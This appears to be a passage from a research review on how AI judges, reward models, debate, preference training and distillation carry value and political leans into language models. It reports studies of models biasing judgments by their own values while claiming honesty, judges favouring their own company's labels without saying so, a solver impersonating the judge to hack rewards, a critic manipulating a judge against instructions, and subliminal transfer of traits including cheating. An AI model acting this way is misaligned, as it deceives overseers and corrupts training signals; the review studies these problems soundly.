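Some of the biases judges show have nothing to do with values. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating that feature while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models, three general-purpose models acting as judges, and human raters (three per pair) then compared the two versions.

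People slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with an average correlation of −0.12 between feature and preference. For the trained reward models, the correlation was +0.36. Neither correlation is large, but because the signs are opposite, a model trained on these rewards would move away from what people preferred. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

The training data was part of the cause. When only one of two answers used a list, the human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and a reward model can learn from this to favor lists regardless of content. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average, though it rose slightly for lists and flattery.

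A judge's preference for a style affects values only if that style is more common with some stances than others. For example, if neutral answers tend to be vaguer than committed ones, a judge that favors vague answers will also reward neutrality. Flattery is a borderline case. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A model that learns to flatter will agree with both supporters and opponents of immigration, so its positions will change from user to user without moving in one direction overall, unless most of the training prompts come from one side.

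A developer could use the same rewriting method to measure value bias directly. They could reverse an answer's stance while keeping its length, tone and quality of evidence the same, and see which version the judge scores higher.

### Reward models that inherit values

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model keeps some of the original model's values. They gave ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, rather than sampling a few answers.

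Compared with the Gemma reward models, the Llama ones ranked words about *agency* (individual achievement), such as "success" and "freedom", higher and words about *communion* (relationships), such as "love" and "friends", lower. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, and the pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split. Communion words still outnumbered agency words in the top ten of both groups, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

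The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. The gap became small only with roughly 100,000 pairs, and a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both at that point.

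This is strong evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values. It is weaker evidence about political or moral positions, because preferring "freedom" to "love" as a one-word answer implies little about views on immigration. Christian and colleagues also infer the effect on finished assistants from the words the reward models score highest, rather than from assistants trained with those rewards. In Constitutional AI, an inherited preference would add to any lean the feedback model had put into the labels.

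### Value leakage in capable models

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that recent models' own values often influence their answers against the user's wishes, which they call *value leakage*. A stronger model will therefore not necessarily follow the written standard more closely or keep its own preferences out.

In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a certain threshold will send money to a good cause and an estimate below it will send money to a bad one. Another version of the prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignores the bet should land on the good side half of the time. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions, the bias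 is:

$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Across nine such questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, or 58% of estimates. The Claude models often revised an estimate until it crossed the threshold, while repeatedly stating that they were being honest. A judge's explanation may therefore not reveal why it chose an answer.

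Another test is closer to the work of a training judge. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each running in its company's coding tool, picked the best of four answers to every question in a file. Labels in the file attributed the answers to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, but the same model had written all of them and the labels were random. An unbiased judge would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled as GPT-4o 26% of the time. GPT-5.4 treated those two labels equally on the proofs, but on everyday instructions each judge favoured its own company's model. Neither judge mentioned the labels in its report to the user.

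A general instruction to judge fairly removed the bias in Claude but not in GPT-5.4. Telling the models to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Hiding labels is an easy fix, and many judges used in training never see them. A developer cannot hide an answer's stance, however, because the judge has to read the answer to score it.

Model judges may be especially prone to bias when two answers are equally good. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities, the correlation between its stated liking for an activity and how often it picked that activity was 0.82. Giving it a coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. If a judge also resolves close comparisons by its own preferences, comparisons between equally good answers on immigration could produce labels that mostly favor one side. A developer could check for this by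 recording ties instead of forcing a choice.

Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so ranking companies by the size of these biases would be unfair. A model could also score low because it has no preference about the outcome, rather than because it keeps its preferences out of its answers.

### What changes when the constitution changes

If models supplied all of the values, rewriting the principles would make no difference. The best-controlled test of this is an older one, by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of votes, and the researchers ranked each statement $s$ by multiplying its support in the groups:

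$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The group-aware consensus score multiplies a statement's support in each group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, which was just too low for the final list. One with 100% and 50% support scores only 0.5, so a large majority could not outvote a reluctant minority.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping the training data, settings and random seeds otherwise the same. The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's but put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social stereotyping than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge.

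The two models did not differ measurably in which American political groups their answers resembled most. But the public's model resembled every group slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This shift in values towards neutrality was at least partly intended, given the principles about impartiality. The selection rule had removed the statements that divided the two groups, which makes the lack of a shift to the left or right less surprising. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so small differences could also be due to chance.

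Later experiments, described in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), found larger changes in models trained on constitutions from different ethical traditions. A consequentialist constitution, which judges acts by their results, moved its model 21 percentage points towards consequentialist answers after training on a broad set of examples. A deontological one, which puts duties first, had no such effect after broad training but moved its model 32 points on average after training on narrow subjects such as harassment. A constitution's effect therefore depends heavily on the training examples used with it.

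In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introducing the constitution from the start of pretraining changed the models' value priorities and their choices on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Introducing it only in a stage between pretraining and post-training did not improve those choices.

The size of the change also varies by principle. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares ten models under four constitutions for medical ethics. Scores for patient autonomy and justice changed most, while scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely moved. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that models trained with a constitution followed prohibitions better than positive instructions, although positively worded principles matched human preferences better. More than half of the public's principles in Huang and colleagues' work were positive, so the trained model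 may have followed some of them only weakly.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss such changes. Bell and colleagues trained models on two constitutions and found little difference in benchmark scores, but one model consistently emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more in its answers. These experiments all vary the written principles. To measure the judge's own contribution, a developer could instead keep the constitution fixed and train two models, each on a different judge's verdicts.

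### Debate as a check on the judge

Deliberation might produce biased data, but it might also correct a biased judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics. They were concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score from the judge without getting better at the task.

In the basic version, one model (the solver) answers a problem and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is right. The judge gives eight verdicts, and the solver's reward is the share that accept the answer. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge decides. If the solver earns a reward of $r$, the critic earns $1 - r$. The same model plays solver and critic and is trained in both roles, while the judge stays fixed. These two versions use the true answers only to measure accuracy, but a third version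 rewards correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Debate raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The 45% figure is neither the rise in accuracy nor the share of reward hacking that debate prevented. Debate helped more later in training, when it kept accuracy near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. This difference matters most when nobody has the true answers, because the developer then cannot tell when to stop training.

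The solver's tricks explain much of the difference. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or commented on the verdict, doing so in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, this behaviour was absent late in training. But the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solving problems, so slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

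The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It quibbled over the wording of problems and, with longer word limits, used bold type and emphatic language. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep training stable, and they acknowledge that this also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors. In some runs, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned the same adversarial style because that style earned more reward. This should worry anyone who relies on written principles, since training overrode a written instruction.

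Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are less concerned about the critic's honesty. They keep only the solver's first answer when people use the model, so the critic works like a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable when false criticism usually fails, as it often does in mathematics, because a judge can check whether a step follows from the one before it.

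On value questions, a critic gains by appealing to whatever the judge already prefers. Suppose a judge favours open borders and the solver gives a balanced answer on immigration. The critic could argue that the answer neglects the suffering of refugees, and the judge would probably find this convincing. Over many rounds, the solver would learn to emphasise refugees from the start. The judge scores both the answer and the criticism with the same bias, $b$ in the equation above, so the debate might increase the bias instead of exposing it. The models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested accepted left-wing arguments more readily than right-wing ones for the same position. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer.

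Debate could still help with the parts of a value question that somebody can check. A critic can point out a false statistic about immigration, a contradiction, or a missing argument when the constitution requires presenting both sides. Specific principles would make this easier than vague ones, because the judge could compare the answer with their wording.

Success would still be hard to measure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that on tasks without clear answers, a more powerful judge could serve as a proxy for the truth. On a question such as immigration, this would measure agreement with that judge's values, so a rising score could mean either a better answer or a closer match to those values.

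## How training turns a lean in the data into a lean in the model

The same lean in deliberation data can leave one model almost unchanged and push another far to one side, depending on the training method. The most detailed evidence for this comes from two sets of experiments. Neither used debates, critiques or compromises, but both controlled the opinions in the training data closely enough to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method.

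### Fine-tuning sets most values early

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained Llama and Qwen models on two public datasets and measured their stances at regular intervals. WildChat, a set of conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised neutrality on immigration by 0.38 in a small Llama model. Neutrality was already close to its peak after 9% of the training, about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes. Alpaca, which an older OpenAI model wrote from 175 human examples, raised neutrality by only 0.01 in the same model and support for immigration by 0.15.

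These changes match the stances in the data, though neither dataset was meant to teach values. Of the WildChat conversations on related topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples supported the topic. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so the model trained on WildChat had probably learned to decline questions about immigration more than to weigh both sides.

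Deliberation data could have the same effect if a developer uses it for SFT. If most revised answers about immigration are neutral, a model that starts out supportive will become more neutral. The dataset doesn't have to be large, since Taubenfeld and colleagues used 2,000 answers to change where a model's debates ended up.

### Preference pairs that barely differ in stance

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training to their fine-tuned models, using DPO and two other methods. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the older approach, trains the model to score well on a reward model and penalizes it for moving away from the starting model. *Simple preference optimization* (SimPO) is a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per word and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed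 margin.

One of the datasets was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs in which AI feedback determined the chosen answer. The table shows how the models' stances changed on two topics.

| Topic and method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate action, PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
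| Climate action, DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Climate action, SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, and most are small compared with the 0.38 change from fine-tuning. But SimPO increased support for climate action by 0.27, about 70% as much, which is too large to dismiss.

They attribute the weak effect to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In most UltraFeedback pairs, the two answers took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. The same was true of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices.

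Even with a small gap, every method reduced neutrality on both topics, and on abortion too. A likely reason is that many of the fine-tuned model's neutral answers were refusals. If training on helpful answers makes refusals rarer, the answers that replace them may take a side. Which side seems to depend on the method, since on immigration DPO replaced the lost neutrality mostly with opposition, while PPO and SimPO replaced it with support. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a dataset can shift a model's stances by rewarding another quality, such as helpfulness.

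### Widening the gap on purpose

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the small gap caused the small shifts by building a dataset with a large gap. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They then ran the training twice, first with every supporting answer as the chosen answer and then with the labels reversed. The table shows the average change across all 11 topics for the small Llama model previously trained on WildChat.

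| Method | Change in support when chosen answers support | Change in opposition when chosen answers oppose |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |

On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.84 with one set of labels and opposition by 0.90 with the other. The texts were identical in both runs, so this is strong evidence that a value gap can drive drift in preference training.

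Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already takes and only partly moves it toward one it rarely takes. Their small Qwen model fits this description, with average gains of 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition. The Llama model does not fit it well, since opposition rose slightly more than support. On one topic, racism, the Llama model's support fell by 0.07 after DPO on supportive answers.

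Training with SimPO on opposing data made the Llama model less supportive on several topics, but it became more neutral rather than opposed. This may be because SimPO's training signal fades once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by the required margin.

PPO on the opposing answers raised opposition by 0.36 on average when the Llama model started from Alpaca, although PPO looks safe in the table and Bhatia and colleagues credit its penalty for moving away from the starting model. The 0.36 figure is uncertain because the paper reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set must be wrong. Even so, a developer should not assume that PPO will keep a model's values from changing.

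### Eleven mixtures of opinion

In real deliberation data, the same side would rarely win every time. Liu and colleagues studied mixed data, using American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison they built 11 datasets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used half of the questions for training, with 25 rewordings of each, and held out the other half.

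The researchers trained three base models (Llama, Qwen and OLMo, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) along five paths. Every path began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the data mixture being tested, and the earlier stages used balanced data.

If a model's answers match the majority answer of group 1 on $n_1$ questions and that of group 2 on $n_2$ questions, its *agreement score* is

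$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $p$ is the share of group 1's answers in the training data. The *amplification score* measures how much further the model leans than its data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

For example, a Llama model trained with SFT on answers that were 60% Democratic had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.12, or 12 points. The next table shows amplification scores in points, averaged over the three models and three comparisons.

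| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The negative scores mean that, on new questions, the models still leaned toward the group with more answers in the data, but less than the data did. This suggests that training on deliberation data is most likely to amplify a lean on the topics that the models debated, and that a weaker lean may spread to other topics.

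Part of the amplification comes from the score, which records only the option to which a model gives the highest probability. A model that had perfectly learned a 60:40 mixture on every question would be scored as choosing the 60% option every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification on the covered questions was smaller for all five paths but did not disappear. The drop was largest for SFT, so the ranking of the paths is less certain than the existence of amplification. Adding general task data to the opinions did not remove the effect either.

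### Why GRPO and reasoning amplified less

GRPO's weaker amplification probably comes from its dependence on differences among the model's own attempts. Each time a question came up, the program drew one group's answer as the target, with probability $p$ for group 1, and rewarded whichever of the model's eight attempts matched it. If $k$ of the eight attempts give group 1's answer, the average advantage of those attempts over many draws is

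$$\bar{A} = (2p - 1)\sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}}$$

ignoring a small part of the reward that depended on wording. With $p = 0.6$, this is 0.20 when the attempts split evenly and 0.08 when seven of the eight agree with group 1. When all eight agree, there is nothing to compare and the signal vanishes. DPO compares two fixed answers, so its signal does not depend on what the model currently writes.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this also explains why DPO followed by GRPO amplified least. DPO makes a model confident in its answers, so its eight attempts mostly agree and GRPO has few differences to learn from. The equation also implies that as long as $p$ is above 0.5, the average push is toward group 1, so longer GRPO training might amplify the lean more.

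Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated amplification on the covered questions. For this version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for each group's answer, and SFT and DPO used both the arguments and the answers. The agreement scores roughly followed the mixture, so the models still learned the lean but did not exaggerate it.

The reason may be that reasoning moves the model's uncertainty from the answer to the argument it writes first. A model that answers directly divides its probability between two options, and its top choice tends to be the side with more training examples. After writing an argument, the models were almost certain of their answer whatever the mix of training examples, so if about 60% of a model's arguments favour one side, about 60% of its answers will too. Liu and colleagues offer a narrower explanation for DPO, that it has little room to raise the probability further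 when a model is already nearly certain. Either way, SFT on full debate transcripts might amplify a lean less than SFT on verdicts alone.

### How the starting model tips the balance

The effect of a preference also depends on what the model would have said before training. This follows from the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most such training still used this Kullback–Leibler penalty in 2026. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

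$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, take the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$, and set it to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

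The terms $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, so they affect only the overall scaling. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

DPO aims at the same optimum. For two answers $A$ and $B$, the odds after training are the old odds times a factor for the preference:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

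Suppose a model supports immigration in 70% of its answers and opposes it in the rest, and the preference data favours support by 60 to 40. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 preference means that $e^{r(A)-r(B)} = 1.5$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds become $\frac{70}{30} \times 1.5 = 3.5$, so support rises to about 78%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and support rises to about 99%.

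| Support before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 99% |

The same 60:40 preference therefore produces very different models. A model that almost never supports immigration barely changes at $\beta = 1$, because the factor multiplies a very small probability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for models that agree with their users. When the shift is small, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's initial probability of the behaviour, so it is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

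The right-hand column matters most, since both Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. But the formula describes an endpoint that real training may not reach. After DPO on 60% Democratic answers, a Llama model that started out balanced had an agreement score of 0.75, whereas a model at the endpoint would prefer the Democratic answer on almost every question. Bhatia and colleagues also report that larger values of $\beta$ allowed larger shifts with DPO, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

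### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which training all but eliminates the answers that a minority prefers. They showed that this can happen even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. In the example above, 60% of raters prefer support and the scores reflect that correctly, yet the model ends up supporting immigration 78% or 99% of the time. Without a penalty, if 51% of people prefer one answer, the model maximises expected reward by giving that answer every time.

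Xiao and colleagues blamed the reference model, because its preferences carry over into the result through the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the main cause is the goal of maximising expected reward, and that the penalty only resists the collapse. The table supports this explanation. A model that starts at exactly 50% has no lean to pass on, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it still ends at 98%. The reference model matters more when $\beta$ is large, as in the rise from 70% to 78%.

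*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model close to the reference and it keeps the answers varied, but a single constant controls both. The paper's remedy gives each job its own weight. If $\alpha$ is the weight on variety and $\gamma$ the weight on closeness, the same derivation leads to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

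With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the model that began at 70% ends at 62%, close to the 60% in the data.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero, which is essentially what Xiao and colleagues had proposed, would give exactly 60%. But the reference model also keeps the text readable. Without it, one small model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is word by word, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore dropped the reference model only for answers to which it already assigned a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the trained models and the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

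These remedies would preserve a 60:40 split whether or not it should be preserved. Reproducing a split found in a survey may be fair to the minority, but if the split comes from copies of a model debating immigration, reproducing it keeps that model's lean.

### Undoing a lean with balanced data

An obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of opinions from both sides. To test this, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to give models different political leans. The resulting Llama models had Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then gave each model a final stage of training on each of the 11 mixtures and checked which mixture, if any, brought its score back to 0.5.

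A second round of SFT brought every starting model, from all three families, to equal agreement when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. SFT trains a model to imitate the new examples regardless of its earlier answers, so it can replace an old lean. The same property makes it risky. SFT alone strongly amplifies a lean in the data, so a small imbalance in the corrective data can create a new lean in the model.

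When the final stage was DPO, balanced data left the models close to their original lean, as the formula predicts. In a 50:50 mixture the two answers get equal rewards, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. Removing the lean requires data that favours the other side. A Llama model previously trained only on Republican answers needed about 70% Democratic answers to become neutral.

Some models could not recover at all with GRPO. The Llama model trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after GRPO rewarded only Democratic ones. Its eight attempts presumably almost always gave the Republican answer, so they all received zero reward and provided no training signal.

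The paths that combined DPO and GRPO did worst overall. When GRPO came last, no mixture restored balance in 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. When DPO came last, the corresponding counts were 3, 7 and 0. The longer paths were at a slight disadvantage because their first two stages both used the original one-sided mixture, which left more to undo. Still, DPO followed by GRPO amplified the lean least in the earlier experiment and often failed to restore balance here, so a method that adds little lean may also be poor at removing one.

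Even a successful correction can be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues studied Llama models whose final stage of training had reversed their original lean, and halved the changes that stage had made to the models' parameters. In models with two training stages, between 48% and 59% of the answers that had favoured the new side switched back. In models whose lean had stayed the same throughout, at most 1% switched. A developer who corrects a lean and then continues training on something else should therefore measure the lean again.

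For debates, balancing could mean keeping an equal number of wins for each side on each topic. With DPO, this should prevent the debates from adding to a lean, but it would not remove a lean the model already has.

### When deliberation data can cause drift

The main condition for preference training to pass a lean from the data to the model is that the value gap usually points the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a theoretical analysis of human raters, traces how a bias the raters share passes through the reward model into the language model.

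SFT shifts a model's stances whenever the example answers take different stances, on average, from those the model would have taken. It does not need a gap between two answers.

The published measurements by Bhatia and colleagues say little about whether deliberation data meets the condition. UltraFeedback is the closer of their two real datasets, because its labels come from AI feedback, but neither dataset is a record of debates or of drafts and revisions. They also measured the gap as a distance, which has no direction. A set of pairs that always favours support and a set that favours each side equally often could have the same average distance. The measure in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) has the same limitation. That study uses it to find the survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, where direction does not matter.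 To detect a consistent gap, a developer needs a signed average for each topic $T$:

$$G_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(\text{support} \mid y_w) - p(\text{support} \mid y_l)\,\right]$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers. A value near zero on every topic would mean that the pairs do not consistently favour support. Doing the same for neutral answers would detect a drift toward or away from taking sides.

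Debates decided by a majority vote would often produce such a gap on contested questions, even without a biased judge. Suppose three copies of a model each support immigration with probability 0.7 and oppose it otherwise. A unanimous vote yields no preference pair. The vote splits two to one for support with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$ and two to one for opposition with probability $3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.189$, so support is the chosen side in $0.441 / 0.630 = 70\%$ of the pairs. The preference in the training data thus comes from the model's own lean. At $\beta = 1$, the formula then raises support from 70% to 84%, and the next round of debates would start from that higher level.

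Critiques produce a gap if they tend to change the draft's stance and the developer uses the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. A critic that turns most firm answers into balanced ones would create a consistent preference for neutrality.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues use GRPO to compare whole negotiation dialogues. The equivalent of a value gap here is a tendency for one side's plans to score higher among the eight attempts. A developer could check for this by recording whose position prevailed in each agreement and comparing the two sides' average scores.

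A value gap near zero would not rule out drift. The fall in neutrality after training on UltraFeedback suggests that a preference for helpful answers can change stances indirectly. Liu and colleagues also found that a teacher model's political lean can pass to a student model through the teacher's answers to mathematics problems.

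## Values carried by data that never mentions them

In *subliminal learning*, a student model takes on a trait of its teacher from training data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025. The mathematics answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues contained no politics, so deleting political passages from the training data would not have kept the teacher's politics out of the student. Researchers still disagree about how often subliminal learning happens outside the laboratory.

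### The number-sequence experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, and learns by SFT to imitate about 10,000 of the remaining replies. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings.

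The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 such lists. With the most favourable settings, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

The experiment also needs a matched control. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) count a trait as transferred only if the student shows it more than both the untrained model and a model trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used the same kind of control and found transfer in eight new tasks. Its datasets include written reasoning about commonsense questions, which is closer to a debate than a list of numbers is.

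A position on immigration may not transfer as easily as a fondness for cats, which is a very simple trait. When Morgulis and Hewitt prompted teachers to hold more complex beliefs, such as "AI is superior to humans", the students did not acquire them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that some complex behaviours, including a tendency to cheat on tasks, do transfer, but only under particular conditions.

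### Why the base model matters

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They recorded the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, with and without the instruction about the trait:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\,\right]$$

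$h$ stands for the activations, $x$ for a prompt, and $s$ for the system prompt. The average difference, $v_{\text{teacher}}$, is a direction in which the instruction pushes the model. When the researchers cancelled this push while the teacher wrote its lists, students no longer picked up the trait, even though the instruction was still in place. Training on the unaltered lists shifted the students' activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

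Suppose the push that makes a model favour cats also makes it write 87 slightly more often than 86. A student trained to write 87 more often can do so by adopting the same push, which also makes it favour cats. In a model with different weights, 87 has no such connection with cats. Consistent with this, the directions that Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in OLMo did not help OLMo predict the lists of a biased Qwen teacher.

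The rule has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found that traits passed weakly between different models through lists of numbers. They also describe earlier work in which a teacher's preference passed between models through its answers to ordinary instructions, even after filtering. Later work suggests that those answers still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often find by reading closely. Debates and critiques are also written in ordinary language, so they could influence a student through such traces as well as through patterns specific to one model.

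### Political leans passed on through schoolwork

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the closest to ordinary practice, where developers often have one model, the teacher, answer questions and train a smaller one on the answers. The teachers in the experiment were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Liu and colleagues had trained on mixtures of survey opinions. They paired teachers with opposite leans, such as one whose answers matched Democrats' on 72% of the relevant questions and one whose answers did so on 26%.

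Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). None of the data asked for an opinion. Three smaller models then learned to reproduce the answers, which were a single number or letter for the first two sets and a full written solution for the third. The preference gap is the difference in agreement score between students of opposite teachers:

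$$\Delta = \text{Agr}(S^+) - \text{Agr}(S^-)$$

If the student of the more Democratic teacher scores 0.52 and the student of the more Republican one scores 0.48, the gap is 4 points. Both students start from the same model and answer the same task questions, so their original lean cancels out. The table gives average gaps in points.

| Model | Survey questions covered in the teachers' training | Other survey questions |
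|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

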